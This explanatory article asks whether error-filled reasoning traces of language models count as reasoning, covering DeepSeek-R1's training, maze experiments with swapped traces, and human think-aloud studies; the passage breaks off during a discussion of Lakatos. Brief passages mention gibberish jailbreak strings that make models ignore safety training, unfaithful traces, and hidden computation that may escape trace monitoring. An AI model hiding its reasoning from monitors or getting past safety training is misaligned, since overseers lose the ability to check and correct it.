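# Do Error-Filled Chains of Thought Count as Genuine Reasoning?

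## What a reasoning trace is and why its errors matter

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the working text that some language models write before giving an answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long trace before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek have since released their own. Traces contain arithmetic errors, restarts and calculations that don't contribute to the answer, but the final answer is often right. Computer scientists disagree about whether such text amounts to reasoning, and much of the disagreement is about the errors.

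### One token at a time

A language model handles text in chunks called tokens, as IEEE Spectrum explains. A token is typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end. The lengthened text becomes the next input, and the model computes new probabilities. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues stress in *Position* (2025) that the input to each round differs from the one before only by the added token.

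This turns the model's own output into a scratchpad. Once "23 − 20 = 3" is in the text, every later round can use the 3. If the text says "23 − 20 = 4" instead, later rounds can use the 4 in the same way. In ordinary generation, a model can't delete a token it has written, which explains some of the mess in a trace. It can correct an error only by adding text that overrides it, such as "wait, that should be 3".

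Each round also involves billions of arithmetic operations inside the model, which leave no written record beyond the one token they produce. A trace may or may not report this hidden computation. Newer designs may do more of their work this way. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model was to use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it operate outside the usual written sequence.

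### From a prompt to a kind of model

Reasoning traces began as a prompting technique. In 2022 Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few solved problems before each new question, with the steps written out. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After an example that gave only the answer, the model's output was 27. After an example with steps, the output included 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training); smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. The same year Kojima, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, reported that adding the words "Let's think step by step" improved results on arithmetic and logic problems even without solved examples.

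These early traces went step by step to an answer without backtracking, and a reader in 2022 could fairly treat an error in one as a sign that its answer was wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that had reached a correct answer to a math word problem. In 48 of them every step was correct, and the other two had reached the answer by coincidence. Of 50 traces that had ended in a wrong answer, 46% contained a minor mistake, such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and the other 54% contained major errors.

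Reasoning models broke that link. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) explains that an ordinary model typically follows one approach and cannot backtrack if it fails, whereas a reasoning model tries several and checks them along the way. OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to change approach when the current one isn't working. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

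OpenAI published neither the traces nor the training method. DeepSeek published much of both in January 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1, and most of what outsiders know about how such models are made begins with that release.

### How training shapes a trace

Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, mostly from web pages and books. They can then turn it into a reasoning model in two main ways.

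In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example texts. Developers collect problems with written solutions, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of a solution more probable given the tokens before it. (Formally, it lowers the sum of −log *p* over the solution's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token.) The model learns to reproduce any wrong turns in the examples too. For *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues had conventional search programs attempt number puzzles and trained a model on 500,000 of the resulting records, including failed attempts. Solutions written by people tend to contain fewer wrong turns, but in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues complain that they often leave out the checking and second thoughts a model would need to learn from.

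Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes and does not prescribe the wording. Guo and colleagues used it alone, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand, to make a forerunner of R1, R1-Zero. They told the model to put its working in one marked space and its answer in another, and rewarded it for a correct answer and for keeping to the format. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training program compared each attempt's reward *r* with the others:

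*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and, leaving format aside, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less. The score applies to the whole attempt, so a wrong turn in the middle of a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues emphasize that the procedure checks the answer and guarantees nothing about the trace. Training still raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew steadily longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, which the researchers called an "aha moment".

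R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in stages. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples in a conversational style, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language, although that reward slightly lowered performance. It used the resulting model to help generate about 800,000 more examples, about 600,000 of them showing reasoning. It then went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on those examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning. So R1's conversational style is partly DeepSeek's choice, and is weak evidence about how the model works.

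### Dead ends and mistakes

The phrase "error-filled" covers several things, and a puzzle small enough to do by hand pulls them apart. The task is to make 59 from 2, 5, 9 and 30, using each number once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Researchers call this kind of puzzle Countdown and often test models on it because it takes some searching. The first move combines one of six pairs of numbers by one of four operations, which makes 24 choices. Three numbers remain, with 12 choices, and then two, with 4. Multiplying these gives 1,152 paths, the figure in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025). A solver might write:

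> 30 × 2 = 60. Only one too many, and I still have 5 and 9. 60 − 5 + 9 = 64. 60 − 9 + 5 = 56. 60 − 5 − 9 = 46. Multiplying or dividing doesn't help. Go back. 30 − 5 = 25. 25 × 2 = 50. 50 + 9 = 59.

The attempt that begins with 30 × 2 is a dead end, an approach that the solver tries and that fails. None of the 48 paths remaining after that first move reaches 59. Yet nothing the solver wrote is false. Thirty times two is 60, and it was sensible to start one away from the target. At "Go back" the solver backtracks, which means returning to an earlier point to try another approach.

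A program can produce any number of dead ends of this kind without making an error. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reproduces a record, in the Stream of Search format, of a program searching for a way to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, and every line of it is true. The program begins with 2 × 5, which makes 10 but leaves the 3 unused. It rules out that branch and another that begins with 2 × 3, then finds 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10.

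Now suppose the solver of the first puzzle starts on the right path and slips:

> 30 − 5 = 25. 25 × 2 = 40. 40 + 9 = 49, which is ten short. Let me check that. 25 × 2 is 50, so 50 + 9 = 59.

"25 × 2 = 40" is a mistake, meaning a false statement or an invalid step. The solver finds and fixes it without anyone pointing it out, which is self-correction. The solver doesn't backtrack, because the approach was sound. An uncaught mistake can make a sound approach look wrong. Without the check, the solver would probably have taken 49 for a failure and abandoned the one approach that works.

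Reflection is the broadest of these terms. It covers any passage that re-examines earlier work in the trace, whether or not anything changes. The reflection that begins "Let me check that" changed the answer, but many don't. Marjanović and colleagues annotated 400 of R1's traces, using another model for the first pass, and found that R1 usually works through to an interim answer and then rechecks it, sometimes many times. One problem asks how much fiber goes into a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 reaches 3, then re-examines what "half that much" refers to three separate times, and gets 3 each time. The researchers call this rumination, after a cow chewing its cud.

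Rechecking can lead away from a right answer as well as toward one. In another of their examples, eight people sit at a round table, and three friends, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. The problem is to count the possible seatings, treating rotations as the same. R1's trace first treats the friends as a block and gets 720, which is correct. It then fixes Pierre's seat with Rosa and Thomas on either side of him and gets 240, which is wrong because it counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle. Allowing for each of the three to sit there would bring the total back to 720. The trace records the conflict and continues. By its thirteenth pass it has reached 240 again, in the eighteenth it drops a new idea almost immediately, and in the twentieth it gets 480.

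### What readers actually see

Most people never see a trace like that. When OpenAI launched o1, it withheld the raw traces and showed a summary written by a model instead. Its reasons included user experience and competitive advantage. It also wanted to monitor the traces for signs of manipulation, which it thought would work only if it did not train them to please anyone. OpenAI's current guide for developers says a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which customers pay for but can't read.

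Anthropic, by contrast, at first chose to show Claude's thought process "in raw form", partly so that users could check its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, but the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, states that what users see is "never the raw chain of thought". A different model writes the summary, and on the newest Claude models even the summary is hidden unless a developer requests it. Google also moved from raw traces to summaries, despite objections from developers who had used the traces to find faults in their products. A Google product manager told VentureBeat that the change was "purely cosmetic". Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that the company's models still generate the full text but return only the summary.

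Summaries make errors harder to study because they can leave out a dead end or correct a mistake without the reader knowing. For this reason, Kambhampati and colleagues limit their argument to raw traces and treat summaries as after-the-fact explanations. Most research therefore relies on models that come with complete traces, mainly R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) offers that model's traces for analysis and safety research but advises developers not to show them to the public.

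It is uncertain how far results from these models apply to the strongest ones. Marjanović and colleagues found that even the open models differ, with Qwen3 working through problems much as R1 does and gpt-oss following a very different pattern. Every researcher interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* acknowledged that failures in such models, especially small ones, may not carry over to the latest commercial systems. The companies could resolve some of this uncertainty by releasing raw traces, but OpenAI released a rewritten summary instead, even for its 2026 proof on the unit distance problem.

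### Three questions in one

The question of whether an error-filled trace counts as genuine reasoning combines three questions: whether the text records reasoning, whether the system that wrote it reasons, and whether the errors are evidence for or against either.

Whether a system reasons and whether its trace is faithful can have different answers. Suppose a model's hidden computation found (30 − 5) × 2 + 9 almost immediately, and the model then wrote out the failed attempt with 30 × 2 because texts of this sort usually include a failed attempt. The model would have solved the puzzle, perhaps by reasoning, but its trace would not be faithful, meaning that it would not accurately report what led to the answer. The search program's record of dead ends, by contrast, is completely accurate, but many people would still hesitate to say that the program reasons.

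Different kinds of error bear on these questions differently. A dead end that the system actually explored doesn't make a trace a worse record, since any real search will have some. A mistake that doesn't carry through to the answer is more troubling. If a trace runs "25 × 2 = 40, 40 + 9 = 59", it reaches the correct total despite getting the product wrong, which raises the suspicion that the 59 came from somewhere other than the written steps. That would make the trace a less reliable record, but it wouldn't tell us how the system reached the answer.

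Three positions dominate the debate. Kambhampati and others argue that traces imitate how people sound when they think and should not be treated as a record of reasoning. Their opponents argue that reasoning consists of trying, failing and correcting, so we should expect a trace to be full of abandoned attempts and repairs. A third group holds that the reasoning happens in the hidden computation, which the written text may reflect well, badly or not at all.

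## The view that messy traces only imitate reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has made the fullest case that traces only look like reasoning. He accepts that writing a trace helps a model reach right answers, but he disputes the usual explanation of why. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) point out in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* that language models imitate the style of almost everything in their training data, which includes people thinking aloud. A model that writes "hmm", "aha!" and "wait a minute" may only be copying the way people sound when they think.

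In a position paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati and colleagues ask researchers to stop describing traces as thoughts and to use the neutral term "intermediate tokens". They object that analyses like DeepSeek's report of an "aha moment" are often qualitative and fail to connect the trace's content to the final answer. They suggest that human-sounding passages imitate "cultural routines", an idea they credit to the psychologist Alison Gopnik. They also expect traces to resemble human thought less with more reinforcement learning, since the reward depends on the answer.

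The complaint that such language begs the question is old in AI. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned against "wishful mnemonics", names that credit a program with the ability its programmer hopes it has. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be proved. McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that it implements some part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell revived the term in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and extended it to the names of tests. A model that beats people on a benchmark named after reading comprehension hasn't necessarily shown a general ability to comprehend what it reads.

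The G0034 exercise also applies to reasoning traces. R1 generates the text marked as thinking in the same way as its answer. If DeepSeek had labelled that text G0034, readers would want evidence before they called it thought. That demand is fair, but a loop called UNDERSTAND might still understand, so the exercise shows only that those who call the text thought have to provide the evidence.

Kambhampati and colleagues think the name does practical harm. In an experiment by members of the group, people who couldn't check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw a trace or a summary alongside it. The group advises checking the answer by other means and no longer treating a readable trace as a reason for trust. Developers could then train traces for accuracy alone, even if the traces no longer looked like language.

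### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati still has to explain why a trace helps, and his explanation builds on an idea that predates reasoning models. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he described what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". While a database returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, so it mixes its sources and may fail to reproduce even an answer it has seen. Kambhampati attributes both the models' apparent creativity and their false statements to this mixing.

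His group changed the names in a familiar puzzle to tell retrieval from planning. In Blocks World, the solver plans a series of moves to rearrange a set of blocks. A "mystery" version of the same puzzle disguises the names of the objects and actions. The new names make no difference to conventional planning software, but GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems and only one of the 600 disguised ones. Among the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, and R1 solved 97% and 42.6%.

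Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam call this a clear step up, but write that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models have moved beyond retrieval. The drop is hard to explain if o1-preview worked only from the rules of the puzzle, because the rules hadn't changed. But a system that only retrieved shouldn't have solved half of the disguised problems, unless "retrieval" is defined much more broadly than it was in 2024.

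On this view, training gradually turns reasoning into retrieval. Each round favours the attempts that reached a correct answer, until the model can guess right on problems that used to take it many tries. This fits what DeepSeek published about its training. But it would also describe a student who practises until the right approach comes to mind at once, and few people would say that the student had stopped reasoning.

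The trace's role in this account is to extend the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some additional text *PA* (for "prompt augmentation") that makes the model more likely to solve it:

P(Sol(LLM(*T* + *PA*), *T*)) > P(Sol(LLM(*T*), *T*))

Here LLM(*x*) is what the model writes after the text *x*, and Sol checks whether that output solves *T*. On this hypothesis, training teaches a model to write a useful *PA* for itself. The inequality doesn't require *PA* to make sense to a reader. Attackers have found gibberish strings that get models to ignore their safety training, and researchers have had some success replacing written steps with dots or unreadable vectors.

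Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the process is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The words hardly matter, though related ones may help, as long as they bring something useful to mind. He finds it implausible that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving the answer, because the way models are trained makes that much harder than guessing.

The group calls the prompt hypothesis speculative, and in this form it is difficult to test against its rival, because a trace that recorded real reasoning would also satisfy the inequality. If a model writes "wait, 25 × 2 is 50" after getting the product wrong, a right answer becomes more likely whether the words act only as a prompt or correct the model's arithmetic. Separating the two explanations requires changing what a trace means while keeping its general form, then checking whether it still helps.

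### An argument from definitions

Bertram Højer, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, reaches a similar conclusion without an experiment. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025), he finds that most definitions describe reasoning as thinking logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. He argues that researchers who study language models now use the word for a format of output, regardless of the process that produced it.

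He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, which is a function κ that takes the text so far, *x*, and gives a probability κ(*y* | *x*) for each possible continuation *y*. If the model followed logic, it would meet two conditions. First, a change *t* that preserves the logic of the text should barely affect the probabilities:

distance between κ(· | *x*) and κ(· | *t*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Second, where a rule of logic leads from *x* to *y*, the model should be nearly certain of *y*:

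κ(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ

Both ε and δ should be close to zero. Suppose *x* is "If it rains, the match is off. It is raining." The model should give "the match is off" a probability near one, and should do the same if snow replaces rain throughout. But training pushes a model to match the statistics of its data and enforces neither condition, so the model meets them only to the extent that regularities in the data happen to make it do so. Højer would therefore replace "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalizing from a sample.

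The Markov description is a weaker argument than Højer suggests. It fits any computer with a finite memory, including one running a program that proves theorems, because the computer's next state depends only on its present one. Højer also grants that writing a trace lets a model compute things it otherwise couldn't. The lack of a guarantee is a better argument, but it would also count against people. Højer cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that a rational decision shouldn't depend on irrelevant differences, but their own research showed that a change of wording easily alters what people choose.

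### Mazes with checkable traces

The group's main evidence comes from an experiment that changes what the traces mean. No program can reliably check whether R1's traces are valid, because R1 can write 30 pages about a small problem in ordinary language that allows several readings. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models on traces with an exact meaning.

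Each of their problems is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of them walls, with a start and a goal. The model has to write a path from one to the other, which needn't be the shortest. The traces come from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps an "open list" of cells it could visit next and gives each cell *n* a score:

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *g* is the number of steps from the start, and *h* is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and the goal, ignoring walls. A\* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, closes it and adds its free neighbours to the list, until it closes the goal.

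Suppose the start is at (1, 3), the goal is at (2, 5) and there are no walls nearby. The cell at (1, 4) is one step from the start and two from the goal, so it scores 3. The cell at (1, 2) is also one step from the start but four from the goal, so it scores 5. A\* therefore tries (1, 4) first. The trace has one line for each cell that A\* adds to the list and one for each cell it closes, with the values of *g* and *h*. When walls block the direct route, A\* explores cells that turn out not to be on the path, so its traces contain plenty of dead ends even though it has made no mistakes.

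The researchers took the design of a small Alibaba model, cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters, and trained it from random starting values, so their models had never seen human language. One learned from 500,000 mazes without loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm, and another from 500,000 grids with randomly scattered walls, where loops can occur. Each example contained the maze, the A\* trace and the correct path. The researchers then tested both models on 1,000 new mazes of each of five kinds. A program replayed every trace and rejected it if it contained an illegal step, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, or if its search led to a different path from the one the model gave.

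Most correct solutions had valid traces, but many didn't. The Wilson model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of those solutions had valid traces. The scattered-wall model solved 56.2% of scattered-wall mazes, and only 81.1% of those solutions had valid traces. The connection was weaker on longer problems. The team trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A\* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. At those lengths, 87.9% of its solutions had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and just over half of those solutions had valid traces.

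For the main test, the researchers shuffled the traces in the training data, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with another maze's A\* trace. They also trained a Wilson model on mazes and paths without traces. The table gives the percentage of mazes each model solved. Depth-first mazes have long corridors, and caves have open chambers and loops.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Wilson | Depth-first | Caves | Scattered walls |
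|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Scattered walls | Correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Scattered walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The swapped models produced no valid traces. They wrote out a search of some other maze but still solved most of the mazes they were given of the kinds they had trained on. When the researchers retrained the scattered-wall models from different starting values, the swapped version was again more accurate. As the share of swapped traces in the training data rose, accuracy first fell, then recovered to match or beat that of the model trained on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness.

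Reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the traces either. It raised the scattered-wall model's accuracy on its own kind of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The swapped Wilson model's accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, but all its traces were still invalid.

The researchers also tested whether a longer trace means harder thinking. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson model wrote longer traces when A\* needed longer ones (rank correlation 0.98), but on scattered-wall mazes the correlation was 0.02. On 100 trivially easy grids with open space around the start and the goal, the model found only five correct paths and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. Trace length was related more to the maze's familiarity than to its difficulty.

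The swapped models are strong evidence against the idea that a trace helps only by working through the problem in writing. Their traces described the wrong maze, so the path presumably came from hidden computation. But a swapped trace is still a correct A\* search of another maze on a grid of the same size, so it can teach a model which cells are neighbours and how distances add up. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that swapped traces keep "some generic domain information". Some of the benefit may therefore come from what the traces teach during training, and not from anything they do while the model is solving a maze. The comparison with the model that saw no traces can't separate these two effects.

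### From mazes to language

A model trained only on mazes is very different from R1, and even more so from the newest commercial systems. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and he dismissed earlier sceptical results from Apple as due to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Outsiders can't check his view against OpenAI's raw traces, but they can investigate whether the maze result holds in a model that has learned human language.

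Valmeekam and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained extensively on ordinary text. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with each step of the A\* search written as an English sentence. They describe the results as largely consistent with those from the small models, but the results look more mixed. On Wilson mazes the model solved 99.7% after training without traces, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones, so there was almost no room for a trace to help. On depth-first mazes, where there was more room, it solved 78.2% without traces and 99.3% with correct ones, and every solution in the latter case had a valid trace. With swapped traces it solved 76.6%, slightly fewer than with none.

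The most surprising result from the small models, that an irrelevant trace is far better than no trace, therefore almost disappeared with Qwen3-8B. Correct traces didn't always help, either. On caves, the model did best without traces (61.5%), worse with correct ones (53.4%) and worst with swapped ones (38.1%). The researchers call these findings preliminary and suspect that Qwen3-8B's earlier training may have included maze problems.

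A more recent paper co-written by Kambhampati, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason for caution. The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters on artificial word problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. One problem asks how many organs a salt marsh has, given facts about the manatees in it and the organs of each manatee. Because a program generates the problems, it can check whether each step in a trace uses the right quantities.

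A model trained on swapped traces still got 82% of answers right on problems of the lengths used in training, but its accuracy fell steeply as problems got longer. It solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15, where a model trained on correct traces solved 98.8%. Beyond the training lengths it scored about 17%, close to the 15% it would have got by always answering zero. The model trained on correct traces solved 83.3% of problems with 20 operations and 58.0% of those with 23. Probably a model can do a short calculation internally whatever the trace contains, but needs to write out relevant steps for a long one. It isn't obvious why mazes should be different. Perhaps a network can work on many parts of a maze at once, whereas each sum in a chain depends on the one before.

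The same study also supports the sceptics. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers from the model trained on correct traces came with invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces would have passed a check of grammar and arithmetic, and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities. A person skimming such a trace could easily miss the fault.

Validity is a strict standard, however. If a step uses the number of manatees in a marsh where it should use the number of salivary glands in a manatee, the program rejects the trace even when both numbers are 21. A model trained on traces with lightly scrambled words produced no valid traces, yet it solved 60.1% of the hardest problems, about the same as the model trained on clean traces. Heavier scrambling cut the figure to 27.8%. An "invalid" trace can be a slightly garbled version of the right steps or a solution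 to a different problem, and the two have very different effects on the answers. Puduppully and colleagues call their conclusions "deliberately narrower" than the claim that traces don't matter. They add that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), at the University of Michigan, ran a related test in ordinary English in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They planted realistic errors in worked solutions to school maths problems, then fine-tuned a base model with a billion parameters on them. Given two attempts at each problem, the model averaged 13.8% accuracy when every example was corrupt, compared with 43.6% when the examples were clean. Part of that drop may come from wrong final answers, which many of the runs also taught, rather than from the traces. Reinforcement learning then brought the models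 to about 60%, almost regardless of how corrupt the examples had been.

After fine-tuning on just eight three-line examples containing false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reinforcement learning reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 35.0% without fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches the form of a trace and that reinforcement learning then makes it functional. The models did learn the look of a worked solution from examples that were wrong, which fits Kambhampati's view. His view fits less well with the claim that reinforcement learning gives the steps a function, because the finished trace would then be more than a style of writing. However, accuracy figures alone can't show that the steps are sound.

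Kambhampati and colleagues argue that traces don't have to mean anything, and that any meaning a reader finds may be "a fortuitous coincidence" of what was in the training data. They don't claim that traces can never have meaning. The maze experiment supports their position well, because one case where irrelevant traces help is enough to show that relevance isn't always necessary, though it can't show that traces are meaningless in general. Valmeekam and colleagues come close to making that general claim when they write that intermediate tokens "do not have end-user interpretability/semantics", but they give a more careful version in the next paragraph.

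The group replies to critics that the burden of proof lies with those who call traces thoughts. It argues that no theory yet links a trace's meaning to the answer, beyond the fact that earlier tokens change the probabilities of later ones, and that there is only circumstantial evidence that traces match a model's internal computation. In the group's own experiment with Qwen3-8B on depth-first mazes, a model trained on relevant traces solved 99.3% of the mazes, and one trained on irrelevant traces solved 76.6%. This difference doesn't show that the traces match the model's internal computation.

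## The view that trying, failing and correcting is reasoning

Kambhampati's group regards the "hmm" and "wait" in a trace as a style imitated from people. Its opponents reply that people do think this way. Psychologists have been recording people working on hard problems for more than half a century, and the recordings are full of false starts, mistakes and second thoughts. If that counts as reasoning in people, the opponents say, errors alone can't rule it out in a model.

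### Thinking aloud

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University had people talk while they solved puzzles, and wrote computer programs meant to go through the same steps. Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving* (1971), summed up their theory a year before their book of the same title came out. In one of their puzzles, each letter stands for a different digit:

> DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

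The solver knows at the start that D is 5. That leaves 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, and someone who tried five a minute would need about a month. Many people finish in ten minutes or less because they work on the columns with the fewest unknowns. In the rightmost column, D + D is 5 + 5, so T is 0 with a carry of 1. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O, so E must be 0 or 9, and since T is already 0, E is 9. The people who solved the puzzle filled in the letters in roughly the same order. Six of the nine remaining letters can be deduced without guessing, and only N, B and O require trial and error.

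Simon and Newell describe such work as a search through a "problem space". Each point in the space is a state, defined by what the solver knows about the problem at that moment. The solver can reach a new state by applying an operation, such as adding up a column. Backtracking, in which the solver gives up on the current state and continues from an earlier one, is equally basic to the theory.

People can examine only about ten states a minute, so they can't search far. They use rules of thumb to pick out promising states, and they usually continue from their current state until they run into serious trouble. Chess players follow one line of moves until they can judge it, then return to the position on the board and follow another. A program with more memory can search more efficiently by keeping a list of promising positions and moving among them, but a person can't hold such a list in mind.

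Solvers also backtrack because they make mistakes. Someone who used the column method without error would never have to take back any of the first six letters. People sometimes have to, and Simon and Newell note that one would not expect this from the puzzle alone.

Under this theory, then, reasoning can include dead ends and mistakes but requires neither. Working out that E is 9, for example, is clearly reasoning, and it involves no failed attempt.

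Think-aloud studies later fell out of favour, largely because transcribing and labelling speech by hand kept them small. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both steps and recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, a puzzle similar to Countdown. Because people differ in how they search, datasets this large should make it easier to compare them with models on the same puzzles.

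### Knowing when to give up

Searching is easy to do badly. Alan Schoenfeld, who studies how people learn mathematics, filmed college and high-school students working on unfamiliar problems. In 1985 he published timelines showing, minute by minute, when they were reading the problem, analysing it, exploring, planning, carrying out a plan or checking. According to his *Learning to think mathematically* (1992), he had more than a hundred tapes, and in roughly 60% of the attempts the students chose an approach quickly and never reconsidered it.

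Slides from a later talk, also called *Learning to Think Mathematically*, give an example. The problem was to find the largest triangle that fits inside a circle and justify the answer. Two students guessed that it would be equilateral and began to compute its area. Twenty minutes later they were still computing, and when Schoenfeld asked how knowing the area would help, they couldn't say. Their guess was right, but the calculation didn't support it.

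Schoenfeld also recorded a mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem. The mathematician could readily recall fewer of the relevant facts than most of the students, and he spent more than half the time trying to understand the problem. He kept commenting on his own progress ("I don't know exactly where to start here") and came up with enough bad ideas "to keep an army of problem solvers busy". He dropped each one before putting much effort into it, and he solved the problem.

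Students can learn to do this. In his problem-solving course, Schoenfeld walked around the room asking students what they were doing, why, and how it would help them. After the course, students stuck to their first idea regardless in fewer than 20% of attempts. One pair made an unfounded assumption, noticed it, and then spent eight and a half minutes on a second bad approach before one of them said, "Let's start all over and forget about this." They found a solution soon afterwards. Schoenfeld considers their work expert-like in this respect because they had left themselves time to find the right approach, even though they found it late.

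These timelines are some of the best evidence for the view that errors are part of reasoning. The students who stuck to one approach were reasoning worse than the mathematician, who kept changing his mind. When a record shows no change of direction, the solver may have known how to solve the problem, or may not have been checking the work.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in 15 language models. They gave each model 100 competition problems and had GPT-5 sort all 410,991 resulting sentences into Schoenfeld's categories, plus one for stating the answer. GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 86% of a test sample. R1 spent about 9% of its tokens exploring and 10% verifying, while Qwen-2.5-32B, an ordinary model, spent under 1% and about 3%. Reasoning models often went back and forth between exploring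 and checking, while ordinary models mostly went straight to calculating. In correct solutions, exploration more often led to a comment on progress or a fresh analysis. In wrong ones, the model more often pressed on or stopped.

That is close to the difference between Schoenfeld's mathematician and his students. But the labels depend on wording. "Maybe" and "suspect" are typical of exploring, and "wrong" is typical of verifying, so a good imitation of a careful solver would get the same labels. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model of only 1.5 billion parameters on examples that R1 had helped to generate, and that model used 13% of its tokens to explore, more than R1 did. A model can evidently pick up this profile from examples. The link with correct answers is harder to attribute to style, although a problem too hard for a model could cause both a wrong answer and clumsy exploration.

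### What a finished proof leaves out

Dead ends are easier to defend than mistakes, but the philosopher Imre Lakatos defended mistakes. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a class discussing Euler's formula for solids with flat faces:

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2

Here *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

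The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. With one face gone, *V* − *E* + *F* should now be 1. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Then remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a corner, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

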